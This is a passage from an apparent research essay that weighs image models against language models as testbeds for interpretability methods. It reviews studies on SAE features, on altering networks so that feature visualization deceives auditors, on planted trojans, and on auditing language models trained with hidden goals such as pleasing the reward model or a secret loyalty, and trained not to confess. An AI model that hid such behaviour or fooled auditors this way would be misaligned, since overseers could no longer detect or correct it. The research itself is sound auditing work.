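| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
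| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features even though it scored lowest on localizability and agreement, so choosing a model by how clear its features felt would have meant choosing one of the worst in the study.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, because none of their scores correlated significantly with how well the models classified pictures, divided them into regions or grouped parts of the same object. They tested only six models, so this is weak evidence of no relation. The correlation between plausibility and skill at dividing pictures into regions was −0.77, which would be a strong trade-off if it held up in a larger sample.

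They did find two properties that went with interpretability. One is locality, which is how tightly a feature's activity concentrates in one part of the picture. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, they measured it as

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Locality is 0 when the heat is even across the picture and 1 when it all falls on one pixel. A model's average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This is probably because it is easier to tell what a feature responds to when it fires only on a dog's ear than when it fires across half the scene and people have to guess what the active parts have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

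The other property is whether a model groups things into the same broad categories as people, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. On one set of human similarity judgements, this correlated at about 0.85 with all three scores. On a second set, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as which butterfly species look most alike, was not clearly related to interpretability.

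The locality finding needs some caution because the team measured locality with the same heatmaps it used to score the clicks and to choose the crops for plausibility. The agreement score doesn't use heatmaps, but participants had still looked at them, and a diffuse heatmap is a less helpful hint. Zimmermann and colleagues had also found in 2023 that neurons with concentrated activity were not reliably easier to interpret. The two results could both be true, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared neurons within their dataset using the older task, whereas Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models using SAE features.

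The gap between supervised and foundation models also depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B is also the only supervised model that matches the foundation models in size. The test may have favoured ViT-B too, since the features were those that mattered most for sorting ImageNet photographs into labelled classes. The study makes a good case that DINOv2 and SigLIP have features people find hard to understand, but it is less convincing about foundation models in general.

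Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing every unit in InceptionV1 with human participants would cost around $25,000. Automated scores would be cheaper, but the existing ones disagree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) applied several to 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. It also introduced a score that uses a language model to infer what a feature responds to from captions of image patches, then predict the feature's activation elsewhere. This score didn't correlate strongly with any of the standard measures, and most of those didn't correlate strongly with one another. The paper checked the new score against people with 16 participants and only two features, "branches" and "water". The correlation was 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so it is still unclear how closely the score matches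 human judgement.

Visualization methods are still improving. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces one that beat MACO, the method Colin and colleagues used for their synthetic images. For 100 SAE features, four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning, without knowing which method had made it. The raters didn't have to predict anything about the features, and people's confidence in DINOv2 shows that a picture can seem clear without leading to accurate predictions.

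### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

All these experiments assume that a visualization has something to do with the neuron's ordinary work. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it doesn't. Suppose that in InceptionV1 one neuron, $F$, responds to feathers and another, $D$, to doughnuts. The team added a small classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of picture that appears during feature visualization. They then created a new neuron, $A$:

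$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

The constant $k$ is large, so when $E$ is 1, as it is for a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ responds to feathers exactly as $F$ does. During visualization $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and the program optimizes the picture for $D$. It therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, even though $A$ does not respond to doughnuts in any real photograph.

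The classifier could tell visualizations from natural images with 99.5 per cent accuracy, because feature visualization starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. By repeating the manipulation across the final layer, the team could shuffle all the visualizations or turn them into the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method used no classifier, and instead added units that stay inactive on natural images but respond to the extreme activations that visualization produces. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

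Someone has to alter the network to do this, so it matters most when an outside auditor examines a model whose developer has something to hide. The auditor couldn't rely on feature visualization alone. Because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by photographs of a class with those produced by the class's visualization. Through the first two thirds of the network, the photographs' activations had about as little in common with the visualization's as with those of photographs from other classes. The similarity to the visualization rose only in the last third.

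From this they conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is too broad, because the test covered only the class neurons in the final layer. A synthetic picture of a cat can have strange colours and textures that produce unusual activity in early layers, and still show the right parts of a cat. But many of the mismatched layers are in the middle of the network, where earlier research had found detectors for parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate those detectors.

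Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a perfect visualization. Let $f(x)$ be a neuron's activation for a picture $x$. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which pictures give the highest and lowest activations, and what those values are, and must predict the activation for every other picture. Always guessing the midpoint guarantees an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

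No other rule for making predictions has a better guarantee. The same pictures can activate two neurons most and least, yet a third picture can activate one neuron almost as strongly as possible and the other hardly at all. A guess that is close for one neuron will then be far off for the other. Knowing that the function comes from a neural network doesn't help. The researcher can't even be sure whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line with a single input.

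The theorem rules out a guarantee, but feature visualization could still support useful predictions, because the theorem covers every function a network could compute, including very strange ones. InceptionV1's neurons are evidently less strange, since Borowski's participants did much better than chance with synthetic images. However, the evidence for that comes from testing people's predictions on real photographs, not from the visualizations themselves. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and other methods to confirm what it suggests.

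### Finding a planted flaw

An auditor needs to find out what is wrong with a network, which is harder than recognising what one neuron responds to. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned this into a test much like the Clarity team's auditing game, with crowd workers as the auditors. They trained a ResNet-50 to have twelve hidden flaws, called trojans, each of which makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image a bullfrog. Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain. The other four were real objects, such as a fork, which might make the network label a photograph a cicada.

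The team tested nine tools that generate or assemble pictures to reveal what triggers a given answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to choose the true trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools. Random guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time.

No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. Combining the tools worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a follow-up contest, gives the earlier benchmark's success rate as 49 per cent. None of the tools worked reliably for the style triggers. The more successful tools, mostly from research on attacking networks, searched for patches or objects that would push the network towards the wrong answer. One form of feature visualization also did fairly well when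 applied to the output neuron for that answer.

Looking at neurons inside the network was much less useful. For each trojan, Casper and colleagues visualized the ten neurons in the layer before the output that contributed most to the wrong answer. They suggest this failed because the network may recognise a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and because each neuron also shows many features unrelated to the trigger. This is a problem for any plan to audit a model by inspecting its neurons one at a time.

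Synthetic images have an advantage that the earlier tests couldn't show. Feature visualization can produce a trigger that nobody has thought to photograph, whereas a set of photographs can reveal a flaw only if it already includes the trigger. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the network. Even when the picture contained the trigger, most of these tools did little or no better than a program that only marks edges.

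Twelve trojans is a small sample, and a real auditor doesn't get a list of eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong, so naturally occurring flaws may be harder to find. They also say it is unclear how much failing this test should count against a tool. The follow-up contest made the task more realistic by adding four secret triggers, which entrants could try to discover by any method.

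### Weak responses and missing features

Most tests of single neurons used pictures from the extremes of the neuron's range. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on two models with the same examples, but took the photographs people had to judge from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and later from the 95th and 85th. Accuracy dropped steeply even at the 99th percentile. For people who relied on synthetic images, it fell almost to chance. Neurons that were easy to interpret in the original test were not always easy to interpret in the harder ones.

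Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that produce its lower activations are often very different, and can't be reliably predicted from those that produce the highest. A neuron that a researcher labels "whiskers" after looking at its top nine photographs may therefore have most of its effect when responding to something else. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts instead of giving it one name.

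A careful visual check can therefore support a plausible description of what activates a neuron or feature most strongly, but it doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that signal. To learn that, researchers have to intervene on the network, as Olah's team did when they removed a dog-head detector.

People also cannot inspect a feature that the tools never extracted. The SAEs in the 2026 study reproduced 71 to 90 per cent of the variation in each model's final layer, so the features that participants could have seen left out at least a tenth of it. The team excluded features that fired on more than a tenth of all image patches, and chose the rest for their importance to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The test would probably not have included the feature behind a flaw that appeared only with a rare trigger.

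## Can language models now be checked as well?

The argument that image models are easier to check depends on a comparison with language models, and our ability to check those has changed a good deal since the argument was first made. In 2021, language models looked hard to check. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They looked for the sentences that most raised one of these numbers, which they called neuron 221. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events on a particular date, such as an RAF pilot's action in September 1940. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these datasets would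 have reached a clear conclusion about the neuron, but the conclusion would have depended on which dataset they used.

The team then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets contained top sentences and which contained random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, against 14 per cent of the random sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets that most activated random directions, which mix all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

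For a direction $v$ and a dataset $S$, the top sentence is

$$x^*_S(v) = \arg\max_{x \in S}\,\langle x, v\rangle$$

where $x$ is a sentence's list of numbers. The direction stays fixed, but the answer depends on $S$. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and that sentences with similar content lie close together. The furthest sentences along almost any direction are therefore near one another and share a topic, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything.

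BERT's neuron 221 is a coordinate of the model's final output, where there was never much reason to expect single coordinates to mean something, so the result is weaker evidence about the neurons inside a model's blocks. Photographs have the same problem, since ImageNet is also just one dataset. Image researchers could get around this by drawing their own curves or building a picture from noise. In 2021, people working on text had no method as good.

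### Transformers with a known circuit

One substitute is to build a network whose workings the researcher already knows. *Curve Circuits* did something like this for part of InceptionV1. *Tracr* (2023) does it for whole transformers, with a compiler that turns a short, readable program into a transformer's weights.

Suppose the program must report, at each position in a string, what share of the letters so far are "x". One block of the network marks position $j$ with $m_j = 1$ if the letter is an "x" and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then gives equal weight to every position up to the current one and averages the marks:

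$$o_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} m_j$$

After "axbx", the network outputs 0.5. A researcher can use this network to test a tool meant to find circuits, without having to argue about interpretation. The tool is wrong if it doesn't pick out the right head.

The obvious weakness is that compiled weights may not resemble the ones training produces, and *Tracr* concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. *InterpBench* (2024) partly addresses this by training networks to follow a known program. During training, the program and the network both process one input, and then the procedure replaces one internal value in each with its value from a second input. It penalizes the network if its output changes differently from the program's. It also penalizes any influence from parts of the network that have no role in the program.

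The benchmark contains 85 such transformers, plus one based on a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". The network built from it has six layers and represents each position with 64 numbers. Because this network was trained to implement the circuit, the circuit is a true description of it, but remains a hypothesis about GPT-2.

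In this respect, text now has better ground truth than InceptionV1, because a model compiled from a program is known to work the way the program does, while InceptionV1's curve detectors may not work the way their handwritten copies do. But the compiled models are tiny and mostly do toy tasks, so they are better for ruling methods out than for showing that a method will work on a large model.

### Scoring a written description

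Compiled models don't help someone who wants to know what a neuron does in a real language model. For that, Bills and colleagues proposed an automatic test in 2023, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe. A language model reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes an explanation. The explanation then serves to predict the activation on each word, and the score is based on the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a$ and the real ones $a$:

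$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, \hat a)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat a}}$$

Simulating activations resembles asking a crowd worker which of two photographs will excite a neuron, except that it covers every word in a passage and needs no people. It takes a lot of computation, so later researchers introduced tests that need less. In one, called fuzzing, a program highlights words in several passages, and a language model that has read the description must identify the passages with the right words highlighted.

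Early descriptions of neurons often fitted poorly, but descriptions had become much better by late 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and write a description of each. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish text that fired the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off, which made Qwen's predictions worse, and then put back activations guessed from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage.

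The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is the closest equivalent to feature visualization for text. The agent doesn't need a gradient or half-words, because it starts from an idea of what activates the neuron and writes ordinary language. A description that survives this has passed a fairly severe test, since the new text comes from outside the dataset that suggested the description. The description of neuron 221 failed when it was applied outside its original dataset.

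I would put less weight on the 95 per cent.

Random text is easy to rule out, much as the image tests were easier when both photographs came from the extremes of a neuron's range. Even a vague description such as "American places" would separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random ones well. The 73 per cent figure also covers only strong firings. Tigges and colleagues defend excluding weak ones on the grounds that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

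That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23. When the rise in error was held at 2.9 per cent, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone explaining a single prediction would have to read a great many descriptions.

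*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also offers a reply to the BERT result itself. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron that fires for unrelated inputs can therefore have quite a simple effect on the output, which a description based only on the passages that activate it most will miss.

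Other researchers describe a whole layer's activity in prose rather than explaining individual neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn a list of activations $h$ into a paragraph, and another to turn the paragraph back into activations $\hat h$. Training minimized the average of $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2$. The second model recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations from the paragraphs.

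This gives the text a known target, the activation, but a paragraph can help to rebuild the activation while containing false statements. Given a passage about a dynasty, the paragraph might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The team therefore looked for outside evidence. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the paragraphs suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated answers, which is strong confirmation. No such confirmation exists for the paragraphs' most safety-relevant use, detecting that a model suspects a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only show that the signal was more common in test transcripts than in real use, and that it weakened when they made the tests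 more realistic.

### Would an untrained network pass?

A description can fit a feature perfectly even if the feature has nothing to do with what the network learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The randomized models can't predict text. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

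In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The method can still detect some differences, because a control that replaced every word with fresh noise scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

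A likely reason is that a random network still preserves a lot about its input. The word "Colorado" enters as the same list of numbers each time, and fixed random weights turn it into another fairly consistent list. An SAE can find that pattern, and "fires on the word Colorado" is an accurate description. To look for something deeper, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words, using the entropy

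$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word $t$. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as features came to depend less on a single word. In random ones it didn't. Trained networks do contain something that random ones lack, then, but the usual scores mostly fail to measure it.

Vision researchers have also tested methods on random weights. Adebayo and colleagues, whom Heap and colleagues cite for the idea, scrambled the weights of image classifiers and found that some tools for highlighting the important parts of a photograph gave much the same result as before. They tested heatmaps, though, not features. Colin and colleagues compared their written descriptions of image features with descriptions of the wrong feature. This comparison shows that a description suits its feature, but it does not show whether training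 put the feature there.

The stricter test is worth running on images because an SAE might find edges even in an untrained image network, and people would probably name them easily. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field found features much like the edge detectors in the mammalian visual cortex by looking for sparse patterns in natural photographs, without using a trained classifier. Gorton's features for the missing curve angles would be better evidence about InceptionV1 if an SAE trained on a scrambled copy failed to produce them. The evidence for the ten original curve neurons is stronger, because they were found without Gorton's SAE.

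### Looking for planted flaws

Researchers have also used the Clarity team's auditing game on language models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind version that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The hidden flaw was a goal of pleasing the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Teams of auditors found it using several methods, including inspecting active SAE features.

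One model is a small sample, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The team counted the attempt as a success if any of the ten was right.

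The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58 per cent. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat on the easiest models and often hurt on the hardest. The agent may be partly responsible, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that it could ignore or misread useful evidence from a tool. Nobody could have shown that a popular tool added so little without a planted answer to serve as ground truth.

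A planted flaw can serve as ground truth only if the model actually has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

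Szablewski and colleagues found a more awkward problem when they planted three harmless quirks in small language models, including a set of false beliefs about baking cakes and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. The versions still differed in how easy they were to detect, and a tool's success depended heavily on the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. Quirks were often harder to find when the team blended them into an existing stage of the model's training instead of adding them afterwards, and usually harder still when one model learned them from another. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training probably resembles the blended quirks more than those in most benchmarks. Casper and colleagues had a similar worry about their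 image trojans.

This matters for the most encouraging recent result, which comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program study. The study tested whether a language model's neurons could be used for safety work without further training. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can check both what activates it and what its vector makes the model more likely to output. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons on this basis, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search.

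The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. The classifiers' advantage matters less because labelled examples exist only for problems that someone has already thought of.

Researchers looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with backdoors, which misbehave when a trigger appears, on models that behaved badly in general after narrow bad training, and on models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison revealed neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find it. When Casper's team visualized neurons in image classifiers, they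 learned little about the planted triggers. Having the original model for comparison probably explains some of the difference. Relying on the original also limits the method, because a flaw present before finetuning would appear in both models, and flaws added by finetuning may be easier to find.

Researchers can now use planted flaws and known circuits to check interpretability methods on language models just as well as on image models, and arguably better. Images still have an advantage when an experimenter needs to change one property by a small, measured amount or compare a network's output with an exact answer.

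| | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Legible inputs | People recognise most pictures at a glance, but can miss patterns that matter to the network | People can read any passage, but the apparent pattern may change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found |
| Controllable stimuli | Angle, size, colour and lighting vary in tiny steps | Writers can swap words or rewrite a prompt, and agents can write text that excites a chosen neuron, but there is no smooth scale |
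| Known outputs | Exact for autoencoders (apart from detail lost in compression) and for networks that store a 3D scene; unknown for the probabilities of a classifier | Exact for compiled programs; unknown for the probability of the next word in ordinary text |
| Known circuits | A handmade copy of InceptionV1's curve circuit, which may not match how the original works | Exact in *Tracr* and trained into the networks of *InterpBench*, all of them small |
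| Planted flaws | Twelve trojans in one ResNet-50, plus four secret ones in a later contest | 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues and over 150 small ones from Szablewski and colleagues, with difficulty that depends on the training method |

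## Are image models cheaper places to develop methods?

If researchers can check language models about as well as image models, an image testbed needs some other advantage, and the usual candidate is size. A reader commenting on Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024) argued that an image generator is far smaller than a language model that is about as impressive at its own task. Researchers therefore have fewer parts to explain and a shorter path from a toy model to one that people actually use.

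The comment's example was Stable Diffusion. Its first version has roughly a billion parameters, while the largest language models have had hundreds of billions for years. Its autoencoder has only about 84 million of those parameters, fewer than the 124 million in GPT-2 small, yet it does a useful job well. The text GPT-2 small writes soon becomes incoherent.

The phrase "equally impressive" is the weak point of the claim, because pictures and prose have no common scale. Someone impressed that a network can light a face correctly will pair image and language models differently from someone waiting for a network to write a proof. Even if the claim is true, it only narrows the gap between a toy image model and Stable Diffusion, not the gap between Stable Diffusion and a language-based agent. The commenter hoped that coming close to fully understanding one convenient model would teach researchers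 how to interpret models in general, but a low parameter count only helps them understand that one model.

### The price of a training run

Researchers can often study a network that someone else has trained, but they have to train their own to introduce a flaw deliberately, watch features form, or compare networks that differ in one respect. For such a comparison, one group retrained InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes.

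The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues report imply about 1.5 billion multiply-adds for each image. Each of these counts as two operations. Training costs about three times as much as just running the network, because working out the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output. That gives 9 billion operations per image. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, and 90 passes through them is a common schedule, although Szegedy and colleagues don't give a total for their own training:

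$$9\times10^{9}\;\times\;1.28\times10^{6}\;\times\;90\;\approx\;1.0\times10^{18}$$

For a language model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, the usual estimate is $6ND$. The six comes from the same reasoning: two operations per parameter, times three for training. For GPT-2 small and 10 billion tokens,

$$6\;\times\;1.24\times10^{8}\;\times\;10^{10}\;\approx\;7.4\times10^{18}$$

The language model takes about seven times as much compute to train as InceptionV1, although it has 18 times as many parameters. The ratios differ because InceptionV1 is convolutional and uses each weight about 220 times per image on average, so its parameter count understates the compute it needs.

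Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a program that does this GPT-2 run in 90 minutes on eight A100s, a type of data-centre GPU. The run takes 12 GPU hours and costs about $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024). An A100 can in theory do 310 trillion operations a second, and the program achieved a little over half of that. At the same efficiency, training InceptionV1 would take 1.7 GPU hours and cost less than $3. The real cost is probably higher, since older convolutional networks seldom use a modern GPU that efficiently. Training ResNet-50, a larger classifier, cost roughly $14 to $62 in entries that Stanford DAWN collected between 2018 and 2020.

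Both amounts of compute are tiny next to what a frontier model uses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below $10^{26}$ operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates about $5\times10^{26}$ operations for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. A run of $10^{26}$ operations uses enough compute to train InceptionV1 about 100 million times or GPT-2 small about 13 million times.

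Some newer image models, however, take about as long to train as language models of similar size. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few training steps of several well-known models on the same GPUs and estimated how long the full original training recipes would take. On one A100, the estimates are 53 days for a vision transformer with 325 million parameters, 59 days for ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network with 390 million), and 50 days for the language model Pythia-410M.

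| Model | Kind | Parameters | A100 hours to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | image | 6.8 million | about 2 (estimate) |
| GPT-2 small, 10 billion tokens | language | 124 million | 12 |
| Pythia-160M | language | 160 million | 336 |
| Pythia-410M | language | 410 million | 1,200 |
| Vision transformer | image | 325 million | 1,272 |
| ConvNeXt | image | 390 million | 1,416 |
| Frontier run of 10²⁶ operations | language | undisclosed | about 160 million (equivalent) |

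Pythia-160M costs much more to train than GPT-2 small, mainly because it trains on about 30 times as much text. The amount of training data and the age of the design can each affect the cost more than whether the model handles images or text.

Small language models also take much less compute to train than they used to, partly because people compete to train them fastest. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a contest to match a fixed GPT-2 small result in the least time on eight H100s. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds in autumn 2025, and Wang (2026) reported a record of 77 seconds in June, from a project that uses AI to improve AI training. An H100 trains the smaller Pythia models about twice as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but even after adjusting for that, the 2025 record used less GPU time than the estimate for InceptionV1.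 The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody has put the same effort into speeding up a classifier from 2014, and the record-holding models use unusual components that may make them odd subjects for study. Still, a researcher who needs a network that takes little compute to train no longer has to choose an image model.

Image models still have an advantage at the very smallest scale. Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench* takes 2.6 seconds on one A100 to train a classifier that sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes, such as frogs and lorries, with 94 per cent accuracy. At that rate, one GPU can train nearly 1,400 networks in an hour. A language model trained for 2.6 seconds can't do anything as recognisable. This is probably the best evidence for the size argument, though the network is far smaller than Stable Diffusion.

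### Taking a finished model apart

Training an SAE takes additional compute. An SAE that expands a residual stream of 768 numbers into 49,152 features has about 75 million weights. An image transformer with patches 32 pixels wide has 50 positions per picture, so one pass through ImageNet supplies 64 million examples. By the same arithmetic as before, an A100 would take about four minutes to run the image model and train the SAE, which is probably less time than it would take to load the photographs.

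GPT-2 small's residual stream is also 768 numbers wide, so training the same SAE takes as much compute per token as per patch. Training on a billion tokens takes a little over an hour, which is much longer than the image job, but both are cheap. SAEs for much larger models are expensive because the compute grows with the width of the model, the number of features and the amount of data. Researchers may be able to avoid some of this expense. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and they used this to trace circuits through the neurons directly, without training an SAE.

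Ready-made tools and models save more time than training that takes little compute, and vision researchers started with fewer of them. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) attributes slow progress on image models to a shortage of usable software and pretrained weights, both of which language researchers already had. Its toolkit closes much of that gap by giving access to more than 75 image and video transformers, over 80 trained SAEs, and toy vision transformers for small experiments. Before it existed, researchers who chose image models to save money on GPUs might have spent the savings on writing their own tools.

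### Which cost is the bottleneck?

Compute limits university researchers in particular. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 of them at 35 institutions in 2024, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. On four A100s, training takes three days for Pythia-160M, 12 for Pythia-410M, 14 for the 325-million-parameter vision transformer and 170 for Pythia-6.9B. The better-equipped groups can therefore train their own small testbed, whether it works on images or text, but not a model the size of Pythia-6.9B.

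People's time usually costs more than compute. Testing every unit of InceptionV1 on human participants would cost an estimated $25,000, thousands of times what it costs to train the network. The curve detector study took months for ten neurons. Two alignment researchers spent three or four months trying to turn an image generator's internals into an editor and learned little. None of this work would have gone much faster with cheaper GPUs.

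The third cost is that a method may work on the testbed and then fail on the model that matters. Let $c$ be the cost of trying an idea on the testbed, $s$ the share of ideas that pass there, $C$ the cost of trying one on the large model, and $p$ the share of passing ideas that work on it. The average cost of finding a working method this way is

$$\frac{c/s + C}{p}$$

Suppose a trial on the large model costs $10,000, one idea in ten passes the first test, and 20 per cent of those work on the large model. With GPT-2 small as the testbed, at $20 a trial, each working method costs $51,000. With InceptionV1, at $3 a trial, it costs $50,150. But if only 15 per cent of the ideas that pass on InceptionV1 work on the large model, the cost rises to almost $67,000. Apart from the two training costs, these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $p$ for either kind of testbed. Whatever the exact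 numbers, once trials are this cheap, making them cheaper saves almost nothing, and a small change in how often methods transfer outweighs the saving.

By the same formula, an image model can be better value even at several times the price, if clearer checks on it raise $p$ by catching bad methods that would have passed on a small language model. The economic case for image testbeds therefore depends much more on the quality of their checks and how well their lessons carry over than on what they cost to train.

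A small language model doesn't guarantee transfer either. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in alignment research, as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Its score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{trained}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

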